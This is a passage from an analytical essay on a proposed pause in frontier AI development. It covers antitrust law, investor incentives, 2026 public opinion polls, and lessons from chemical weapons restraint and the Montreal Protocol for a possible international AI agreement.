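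A court might see catastrophic risk differently, since most of the potential victims have no dealings with the companies. But few company lawyers would want to test this, because a loss could mean paying triple damages. Even a friendly administration in Washington could not stop state attorneys general from suing.

It is reasonable to be suspicious of agreements between companies to pause development, because the companies could keep selling their existing models while spending much less on the next ones, which might raise their profits for a while. Higher profits would make investors more likely to accept a pause, but would also make it harder to defend in court.

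Congress could remove the antitrust problem by requiring a pause, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead thinks this is the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they could use it to say which safety agreements they would judge on their merits. Meanwhile, companies can lobby together for a binding limit. American courts have protected joint lobbying by competitors since the 1960s, even for laws that would restrict competition.

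### Investors and voters

Anthropic raised money at a valuation close to $1 trillion in 2026, and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few days before it proposed a conditional pause, according to Scientific American. Sceptics saw the proposal as advertising, because a company's fear of its own product implies that the product is powerful. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big AI companies were all "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

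The timing of the share sale doesn't show whether Anthropic was sincere, since a company can believe its warnings and also profit from them. The sale matters more for its later effects. People who buy shares at such a price are paying for years of rapid growth, and they would probably resist a slowdown that put it at risk. Investors are therefore a serious obstacle to a company that wants to pause alone, but they would have less reason to oppose a law that also slowed its competitors.

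AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% think development is too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

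These polls are less helpful to supporters of a slowdown than they look. The question of whether AI is developing too fast doesn't mention possible harm to the economy or losing ground to China. Voters who dislike AI may also choose candidates based on other issues. But the agreement between the parties is unusual in American politics, and it means that a politician who proposed a limit would face little opposition from voters. The main resistance would come from the industry and from people worried about China.

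Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia were more excited about AI and people in North America and Europe were more nervous. Public pressure for a slowdown is therefore likely to be weaker in China than in North America or Europe, and the Chinese public also has less influence on policy.

### Technologies that governments restrained after they had spread

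Governments have restrained some technologies long after many countries had them. Chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, although an 1899 international declaration had banned shells filled with poison gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let countries keep making them. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States all had large stocks and hardly used them against each other on the battlefield.

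Fear of retaliation was one reason for the restraint. Gas also had limited military value against soldiers with masks, and it hindered an advancing army. In the payoff table, using gas first was therefore worth little, so restraint held for years between enemies who otherwise did not trust each other. Restraint often failed when the victims could not retaliate, as when Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s.

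A ban on possessing chemical weapons took much longer, until the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. It has inspectors and limits sales of certain chemicals to countries outside it. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The convention has made chemical weapons rare, even though Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, kept some of its weapons secret and used chemical weapons again.

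Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a closer match because they were profitable. By the 1970s, people worldwide used these chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, but the industry disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had fully established the cause of the hole.

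The protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs, and governments tightened it as the evidence and the substitutes improved. Several features made it attractive to join and costly to stay out:

- A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, supported international limits from 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes.
- Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside.
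- Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch.
- Scientists could detect large violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and the world has phased out nearly all of the chemicals that the protocol controls.

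A frontier AI agreement would have some of the advantages that helped the Montreal Protocol phase out CFCs. Chip production is even more concentrated than CFC production was, and members could refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, much as the protocol restricted trade with non-members. The protocol also gave poorer countries extra time and money to comply. Guaranteed access to chips or safe models could similarly encourage China and smaller countries to join, and would address the complaint that a slowdown only protects the leader.

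More capable AI models would be harder to give up than CFCs because they have no substitute, whereas refrigerators work about as well without CFCs. A pause that left existing models in use would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. Cheating would also bring much larger gains, because a country could use more capable AI to overtake a rival, while a factory that violated the Montreal Protocol only made some extra money.

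Speed is another difference. The treaty on CFCs came thirteen years after the first warning, and ending nearly all production in rich countries took nine more. The ozone hole over Antarctica helped because it was large, measurable and hard to blame on a political opponent. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed Amodei, but it killed nobody and did little economic damage, and many governments have continued as before.
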